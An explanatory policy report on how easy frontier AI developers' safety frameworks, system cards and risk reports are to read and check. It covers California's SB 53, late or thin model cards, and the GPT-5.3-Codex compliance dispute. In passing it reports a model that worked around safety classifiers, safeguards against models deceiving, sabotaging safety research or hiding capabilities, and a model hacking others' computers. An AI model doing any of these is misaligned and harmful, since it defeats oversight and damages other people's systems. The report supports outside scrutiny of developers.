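# How easy are frontier AI safety reports to read and check? Frameworks, system cards and the risk results they leave out or bury

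## What do developers publish about a model's dangers, and what makes a report legible?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, publish documents describing which severe harms they test for, how each model scored and why they released it. A biosecurity researcher might open these documents on release day to find out whether the model reached the developer's own threshold for help with biological weapons. A developer that has done the testing should have an answer. How long the researcher needs to find it, and whether she can then check it, varies between developers and even between risks in the same document.

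### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a standing policy that names severe risks, sets thresholds for them and commits the developer to certain steps when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the current versions from three leading developers.

Developers usually publish their verdict on a particular model in a system card or model card, which comes out with the model and covers its abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. They use the two names loosely. For example, the introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the document a model card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for system cards, distinguishes the two by treating the model card as one part of a larger card about the whole system around the model. It also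 lists which companies use which name.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the company's model cards as a source of "essential information". Google puts the danger tests in a separate framework report, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applies its safety framework to one model. On its safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to these reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries.

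In February 2026, Anthropic added another type of document, the risk report, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). A risk report makes a case for how much risk a developer's models pose overall. It covers several models, including some that only Anthropic's staff use, and a new one appears every three to six months, whether or not a model has just been released. The system card for a new model explains how that model changes the argument in the latest risk report, so the card alone gives readers only part of that argument.

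Today's safety reports grew out of the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one to two pages for any trained model. They worried about software that works well on average but badly for some people, as commercial face recognition had for darker-skinned women, so the card centred on performance figures for each demographic group. Its nine sections ran from basic details and intended use to caveats. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments.

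Developers began publishing safety frameworks about five years later. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies that had done so by the end of 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

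Once developers had set thresholds, many used their system cards to report whether a model had reached them, along with much else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to a single model, which Anthropic offers in a general version and a less restricted one for vetted users. About 31 pages deal with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and roughly half of those cover chemical and biological weapons. The assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, takes 49 pages, and the model's possible welfare takes 27. Another 40 cover ordinary abilities such as coding.

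People read these documents for different purposes. Engineers who want to build on a model look for known weaknesses so they can add their own controls. Policymakers want to know how a model may fail. Outside reviewers, who don't work for the developer, judge the report itself. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, for instance, is an attempt to assess Anthropic's verdict on the biological risk of Mythos 5.1 from public evidence alone. Such reading sometimes changes what a company does. In the card for an earlier model, Anthropic disclosed that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' queries without telling them. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a massive negative reaction and a fix within 48 hours.

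### From threat model to release decision

A developer reaches a verdict like "below the threshold" through a series of steps, then bases other decisions on it. The table shows the whole sequence for an invented developer and model.

| Link | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A route by which the model could lead to severe harm | Someone with a biology degree and no specialist training tries to make a known pathogen |
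| Capability threshold | The level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards | The model at least doubles such a person's chance of completing the work |
| Test | An experiment that stands in for the threat | 40 biology graduates try a harmless task of similar difficulty, 20 with the model and 20 with only a search engine |
| Result | The scores | 9 of 20 succeed with the model (45%), 6 of 20 without it (30%) |
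| Threshold determination | The developer's stated verdict on whether the model has reached the threshold | Below the threshold: success rises 1.5-fold, short of the 2-fold mark |
| Safeguards | Measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour | A filter that stops 98 of 100 harmful requests in testing |
| Remaining risk | The danger that is left with the safeguards in place | Low, in the developer's view: few requests get through, and the work takes dozens of answers |
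| Release decision | Who gets the model, and on what terms | General release with the filter on |

The search-engine group's 30% is the baseline, the score the developer compares the model's result with. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much more someone attempting harm can do with the model than without it. The reliability of the 45% depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability. If the model refused half the questions, or lacked tools that a determined user would give it, the 45% is too low.

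Readers also need the counts to judge the result. With only 20 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-fold increase runs from about 0.7 to 3.4, so the trial is compatible both with a model that gives no help and with one well past the threshold. A reader can work this out from the counts in a couple of minutes, but not from the verdict alone. The claim about remaining risk is also doubtful, because it assumes that each request has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, and a trick that works once may work every time.

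Developers often also set a lower alert threshold, a test score that indicates a model may soon be close to the capability threshold. If the invented developer had set its alert threshold at 40% success, the model would have crossed it with a score of 45%, while the developer still judged it to be below the capability threshold. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Readers therefore need to know which kind of threshold a model has crossed to understand what the result means.

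Real test results rarely decide the verdict on their own. For known biological weapons, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 through three sets of automated tests and published, ahead of the scores, what results it would consider notable. On two long virology tasks the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images the mark was 0.221, the experts' average, and the model scored 0.58. The last test asked for DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. The model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark required all ten. Anthropic also says it has lost confidence in that test as a guide to whether the designs would work. It weighed these results with other evidence and applied the safeguards that go with the threshold. Developers sometimes apply these safeguards without concluding that a model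 has reached the threshold, which is called a precautionary classification.

A standard reporting format cannot establish whether a model's test scores are good enough for safety, so the developer has to explain that. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers published test results into one layout but leaves this question out, because the criteria depend on the setting.

The verdict on whether a model has reached a capability level matters more under some frameworks than others. Under Google's, a model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk for release, and only models that reach one get a formal assessment of remaining risk. A model wrongly judged to be below every level would therefore skip the later steps. Anthropic relies less on the verdict, and writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards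 for that threshold are already in place. This is sensible engineering, since the answer would not change the safeguards, but it is less helpful to the biosecurity researcher who wants to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

She also has to know which company's threshold she is reading about, because the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI and looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is significant help to people with basic technical training, with no date or baseline in the definition. METR's survey found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, so her question, as she asked it, had no answer for the other three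 companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

### Four tests of legibility

Legibility is how easily a competent outsider can find a report's key results, understand them and check them. Splitting this into four tests is useful because a report can pass some and fail others, and each failure needs a different fix.

The developer must have published the result, but sometimes it is missing altogether. When Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small, non-frontier open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the fields for safety tests and outside risk assessments all came out as "N.A."

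A risk result must also be easy to find, so that a reader who starts where readers normally start can reach it without reading the whole report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point overview of what matters most for safety. The first point is that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels, and it includes a plain explanation of what such a model can do. None of the seven points gives a verdict on biology, so a reader can learn the cybersecurity result in a minute but has to search a very long web page for the biology one.

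A clear result can be read in only one way. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a summary that covers biological weapons on its second page, where the result is very easy to find but not clear. Anthropic judges there that the model has the capabilities for known weapons, but thirteen pages later it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence.

Finally, a result is checkable if readers have enough evidence to decide whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's policy counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" when, among other things, someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Results can also be hard to check for reasons other than redaction. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot substitute for the rare specialists who could design a novel weapon. MCNAIR observes that this conclusion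 rests mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas lacking. Outsiders can read a summary of what those people thought but cannot rerun the sessions.

Dhar and colleagues divide the problem differently. They reviewed 68 papers on how people report AI evaluations and sorted the complaints under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Their accessibility heading covers both finding a result and interpreting it. For danger verdicts it seems better to separate the two, because a vague summary page can make a result easier to find without making it easier to interpret.

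### Length and candour

More detail in a safety report helps readers check a result, but it can also make the result harder to find, and extra pages don't help if they are about something else. The usual complaint is that there is too little public safety reporting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, lists a lack of detail and comprehensiveness among the reasons test results are hard to use.

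The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long and candid in many places. Anthropic reports that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers, and that it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. But the argument about known biological weapons has a gap near the end, and the rest of the card doesn't make up for it. Anthropic rates the remaining risk as low "but still not negligible", and for the reasons it refers readers to the August 2026 risk report, a separate document whose public version has redactions.

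A short statement can do better on most of the tests. In the introduction to its o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI wrote that neither model reached the High threshold in any of its three tracked categories, one of which is biological and chemical capability. That sentence is present, easy to find and hard to misread. Readers depend on the test descriptions further down to check it, and those can also be short. For the invented model above, the task, the test conditions, the 2-fold mark and the two counts, 9 of 20 and 6 of 20, could fit on a page.

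## What must be published, and when have reports come late or not at all?

No American law required a developer to publish even that one page until California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Before then, developers had made only promises, which nobody could enforce, though outsiders could quote them when criticizing a company.

### From pledges to rules

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on every significant new public release. Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and had no deadline.

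The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on thresholds but covered individual models in less detail, and they did not include a promise to publish a report alongside each one. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to assess models before deploying them. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and to explain what part outsiders play in the assessments.

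European rules give the regulator much more information than the public. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the European AI Office a model report on each of its most capable models. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable. The developer publishes a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

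### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's default cut-off for its strictest duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such differences in definition and scope look small but have often held up legislation.

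The law deals with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
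- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who directs a cyberattack and uses the model as an assistant doesn't obviously fit any of these. An earlier draft covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final text doesn't mention assistance. Developers' own cybersecurity thresholds often concern that kind of help, so some results in their system cards may go beyond what the law requires.

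A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include how it defines and tests for thresholds, which safeguards it applies in response, how it reviews the tests and safeguards before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), incident response and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

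The transparency report is the document that accompanies a model. A developer must publish it before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. Much of the content is humdrum: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of four further things:

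- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

Developers must publish both the framework and the transparency report "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, a phrase the law doesn't define. A system card or model card can serve as the transparency report, so developers don't have to write a separate one. But allowing this probably also means that a result on page 150 of a long card counts as published.

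Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025 on a separate portal for compliance documents, which shows how loosely the phrase can be read. One reader complained that the page made the document hard to download or copy from, and eventually got the file by having an AI model trace the page's network traffic. Readers need text they can copy if they want to search a framework for a threshold or quote it in a complaint. The document is important despite its obscurity because Anthropic treats it as its compliance framework under the law and describes the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The verdicts in Anthropic's system cards therefore probably concern commitments that California can't enforce directly.

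Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Assessments of risk from internal use don't reach the public. Large developers send summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

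A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

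### Must a developer say whether a model crossed a threshold?

SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to report whether a model has reached a risk threshold, though an earlier draft did. *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that the bill's author had accepted. One would have required transparency reports to state "whether a catastrophic risk threshold or dangerous capability threshold has been attained". Another would have required a developer whose model reached a threshold for the first time to report that to the Attorney General as a critical safety incident. The committee reasoned that outside experts could check developers' reports by testing models against the same thresholds.

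By September, the bill no longer contained the threshold provisions. In its second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that changes to the bill since its earlier hearing, including simpler disclosure requirements, had addressed opponents' concerns. The table compares the July amendments with the law on the points that matter most to an outside reader.

| Point | July 2025 amendments | Final law |
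|---|---|---|
| Threshold determination | The transparency report states whether the model reached a threshold and what the developer did about it | No explicit duty; summaries of assessments and their results |
| Reasoning | The developer explains why its evidence leads to its results | No such duty |
| Repeatability | The framework describes how far outsiders could reproduce the tests | No such duty |
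| Internal use | Public assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a serious danger | $1 million per violation |

The Attorney General could still argue that the final text covers whether a model reached a threshold, since that is the natural "result" of an assessment under a framework built around thresholds. A developer could answer that a summary of scores and a statement that risk is low also count as results. The developer's reading seems at least as easy to defend, because legislators considered the explicit wording and dropped it.

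New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Transparency reports are due before or at deployment, as in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

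Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No other state requires third-party audits of frontier developers, although six companies have separately agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws otherwise very similar in scope and substance, so New York and Illinois probably don't require developers to state a verdict either. In Europe, the model report contains the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, which should make the verdict plain to the regulator, but the public summary can be much vaguer.

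### The Gemini 2.5 Pro delay

The best-documented late report dates from when only pledges applied. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free to anyone without publishing anything about its safety tests. The campaign group PauseAI gives this date in background notes to an open letter about the case.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A day later, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini instead told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. Google had still not published a card on 9 April, fifteen days after the launch.

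The "experimental" defence is hard to accept for a model that anyone could use. Users know from the label to expect flaws, but the label doesn't limit who can try to misuse the model. Google has applied the same reasoning to Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no entry for that model because, according to a footnote, the company released it "as an experimental model only".

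Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro later in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and found its lateness and lack of detail worrisome, Fortune reported. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model family became fully available. It repeated this plan, with one technical report per model family, in the 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google also added a mention of external testers to the card but did not name them, so readers could not ask them about the findings.

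The longer report came out in late June, three months after the public first got access. At the end of August, Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covered a letter from politicians who thought the company had broken its word. Critics had already pointed to the White House commitments and to a voluntary code of conduct from October 2023.

Whether Google broke its promise is open to interpretation, because the White House text set no deadline and Google did eventually publish a report on the model. But a pledge to report on public releases loses most of its value if the company can publish the report after months of public use. The delay also withheld information that a security team deciding in early April how to prepare would have wanted. According to the model card passage that the California committee reproduced, the model had passed Google's alert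 threshold for cyberattacks, and Google thought later versions might reach the critical level itself within a few months.

SB 53 would treat the same sequence much more strictly if the model was large enough to be covered. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and the definition has no exception for experimental releases, so a free public launch without a transparency report would violate the law from the first day.

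### Other gaps in 2025

OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card, as Fortune noted in April 2025. That same month it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. This is a stronger argument than calling a model "experimental", since a weaker model may add little danger to what is already available. But the developer itself decides whether a model counts as frontier, and without a report outsiders have little evidence to dispute that decision.

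Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Fortune described it as about as brief and limited as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case for publishing full results on release day is stronger for Llama because its weights are downloadable, and Meta can't recall copies or add a filter to them afterwards. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

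These cases involve at least three kinds of failure. GPT-4.1 had no report, Deep Research and Grok 4 had late ones, and Llama 4 had a thin one. A deadline like California's deals well with late reports but does less about thin ones, because the law requires only "summaries" and sets no minimum level of detail.

### The record since January 2026

Google's first Gemini 4 model is a less obvious test of the new deadline. On 30 September 2026, the company gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was holding the model back from the general public for the time being. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google explained its approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa,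 2026). Google's index gives the same date for Argon's model card.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more substantial than anything the company published in April 2025. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks runs from page 21 to page 31, which is longer than the entire first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report also has an executive summary and a section on independent external testing.

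Outsiders can't tell whether Google owed the public a transparency report on 30 September without knowing what its partners did with Argon. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party counts as deployment unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the partners mostly probed Argon and sent their findings back to Google, the exception would apply and the report was not yet due. If they mostly used it to find vulnerabilities in their own software, Google had deployed it, and a report on 13 October was late unless the company had already published the required summaries elsewhere. There is a reasonable case for the delay either way, since giving a few vetted partners access poses much less risk than a public release. But developers now often give their most capable models to selected users first, and if the exception is read broadly enough to cover most such launches,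 the public could regularly wait weeks for results on those models.

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next model on 28 October as the company's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, only selected users had access at that point. Almost four weeks later, on 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards listed one for Argon but none for Carbon. Google could have published a report elsewhere on its site, but it would be hard to call that report conspicuous when a reader who starts at the index would not find it.

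The index also makes deadlines hard to check because it gives only one date per model, on which Google "published or updated" the card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, so the entry omits both the weeks without a card and the six-page version from April. A second column with the date of first publication would fix this.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the meaning of a company's framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety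 law*).

The complaint says OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the complaint, OpenAI declared that the model had reached the High level but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. This would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

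OpenAI rejected the group's reading and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its own experts' judgement confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the new model's system card.

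Critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI could not show that the new one lacked the relevant ability. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies while it develops better tests.

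The two disagreements need different evidence. Deciding what the framework required means interpreting its text. Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the timing looks bad, because it published the clarification in the same document that announced the model, so outsiders could not have known the rule before the company applied it. If the clarification amounted to a material change, SB 53 also required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is an empirical question, and outsiders depend on proxy tests that OpenAI chose and judgements that it made in private.

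The good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI much in court. It protects statements about compliance, but the law's penalty for failing to follow the framework has no equivalent exception. A court that rejected OpenAI's reading of the law could find a violation even if the company sincerely believed that reading. It is unclear whether a court will ever consider the point. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

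### Who checks compliance

The complaint came about as one critic of the law had predicted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The July draft would have given some of this work to auditors, whose yearly report would have covered whether a developer had followed its framework and any place where the framework was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". The Codex dispute closely fits that last description, but the audits would not have started until 2030.

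Incident reporting also has gaps. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI. The law's definitions help explain why, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into someone else's computers and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it as a loss of control.

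Supporters see these as problems to fix within a sound approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the power to verify what the companies say. Some supporters helped shape this approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for instance, co-led the working group whose recommendations SB 53 draws on, and has since joined Anthropic.

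Even so, the Carnegie group treats verification as unfinished. They write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state still has to decide how much detail frameworks should include. In the Codex case, OpenAI could have settled half the argument before the model came out by adding a sentence to its framework saying whether high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the extra safeguards.

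## How do the main developers arrange their reports, and where do they put the key results?

A reader judging a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex first has to find the developer's verdict, and each main developer arranges its reports differently. The table compares one report from each of five companies. The document count is the number of documents a reader has to open to see the verdicts, the safeguards and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

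| Report | Documents | Length | Summary and first verdicts | All risk areas in one place? | Safeguards beside the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 2: card and risk report | About 210 pages | Summary on pp. 2–5, first verdict on p. 2 | Prose on pp. 15–17, without cybersecurity | Yes, for biology |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | 1 | Web pages | One verdict in the section 1 overview, all three in section 2 | Yes, in two paragraphs | Nearby, in section 2.2 |
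| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 1 | More than 90 pages | Summary on pp. 5–7, biology conclusion on p. 31 | Overview on pp. 14–17 | No, mainly on pp. 8–12 and 55–62 |
| Meta, Muse Spark Contemplating | 2: this report and the one for Muse Spark | Not counted | Opening paragraphs | One sentence for all areas | In the Muse Spark report |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | 1 | 7 pages plus references | "Low risk" on p. 2, with no threshold verdict | Prose on p. 2 | Yes, after each set of results |

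Three of these companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's November card appears to keep the order of the one in the table, judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The xAI card in the table is the oldest, and the company has since improved on it. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) calls the card for Grok 4.6 the first extensive documentation for any Grok model.

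### Finding the verdict

Anthropic puts its main verdicts early. The biology result for Mythos 5.1 is on the first page of the summary. Pages 15 to 17 cover the main threats again and define each one just above its verdict. For biology, they also list the safeguards just below the verdict. Readers who only want to know what Anthropic concluded and how it responded can stop there.

But one threshold result appears outside the section on catastrophic risk thresholds, which ends on page 44. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model trained without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test seems too easy to separate strong models and because the targets were simulated people. The result appears on page 3, under "Agentic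 safety", and in full from page 79, so a reader who went straight to the section on thresholds would probably miss it.

OpenAI has changed where it puts its verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives all three in the introduction. The company treats the models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and as below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, opened its overview with the cybersecurity verdict but gave the full assessment in section 10. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that card, says that Anthropic typically opens with this material and OpenAI closes with it.

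According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had moved the assessment up to section 2 by November. Two paragraphs there state every verdict plainly. Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra, but not Sol, also meets the High threshold for self-improvement. The seven-point overview before that section is much less complete. As Mowshowitz reproduces it, the overview gives the self-improvement verdict and describes the models as OpenAI's most capable for cybersecurity, but doesn't mention the Critical threshold or biology.

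Someone who read only OpenAI's opening page would therefore have learned all three verdicts in July, but only the cybersecurity verdict in September and only the self-improvement verdict in November. This is probably because OpenAI now uses the overview to report what is new. Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement. That works for people who read every card, but someone reading their first card in November could conclude that self-improvement was the only threshold the model had crossed.

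The web format can make evidence easier to find. In the two paragraphs on GPT-6.2, the name of each risk links to the page with the evidence for it. But a web card has no page numbers to cite, and its content can grow after release. OpenAI added notes and results from updated alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. It recorded both changes in a log at the top of the card.

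### Google's move to a single report

In November 2025, Google still split its reporting on Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card and a framework report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares eight release documents from four companies, also counts a methodology supplement, for a total of three documents. The model card included the overall verdict that the model had reached none of Google's critical levels, but readers needed the framework report to learn what those levels were and how Google had tested for them.

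Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is also labeled "essential information", so some readers probably read no further. Samadi thinks splitting the material into several documents can be clearer than one long report if readers have a stable way to navigate them, but that this approach is weak when the short card circulates alone.

On page 5 of its framework report, Google put all five risk areas in a single table, a feature that the other companies could copy. The table gave the main result for each area, the critical capability level (CCL) Google was testing for, and a column headed "CCL reached?", where all five entries were "CCL not reached". Each later chapter opened with a box containing the level's definition, the verdict and a one-sentence explanation.

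The table had no column for safeguards, though, which made the biology result look simpler than it was. Google was keeping safeguards in place for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a precaution. It had earlier been unable to rule out that a previous model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, although later analysis found that it had not. Google explained this on page 4, but the table row for those risks gave only the test findings and the verdict, so anyone who copied the table into a briefing would have left out the precaution.

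With Gemini 4 Argon, Google moved the frontier safety material into one long *Safety & Security Report*, so readers no longer have to find a second document to learn how Google tested the model. The report also has much more on safeguards, with separate chapters on which harmful requests they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them). But some related results are far apart. The biology conclusion is on page 31, and the jailbreak results for chemical and biological harm are on page 61, after the chapters on cybersecurity and manipulation.

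This order makes sense for Google, because the same filters and monitoring serve several risks and one team may well have tested them together. But the biosecurity researcher has to look in two places, thirty pages apart, to learn whether the model is dangerous in her field and whether the safeguards hold there. Google could solve most of the problem by ending each risk chapter with a line that gives the main safeguard result and its page number.

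Samadi prefers the arrangement in Meta's report on Muse Spark. Meta first reported that, without safeguards, the model had probably reached Meta's high-risk category in chemistry and biology. It then described the safeguards and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. This order separates what the model can do from what an ordinary user can get out of it, which people easily confuse. Samadi also warns that a report this dense can make readers confident before they have understood its limits.

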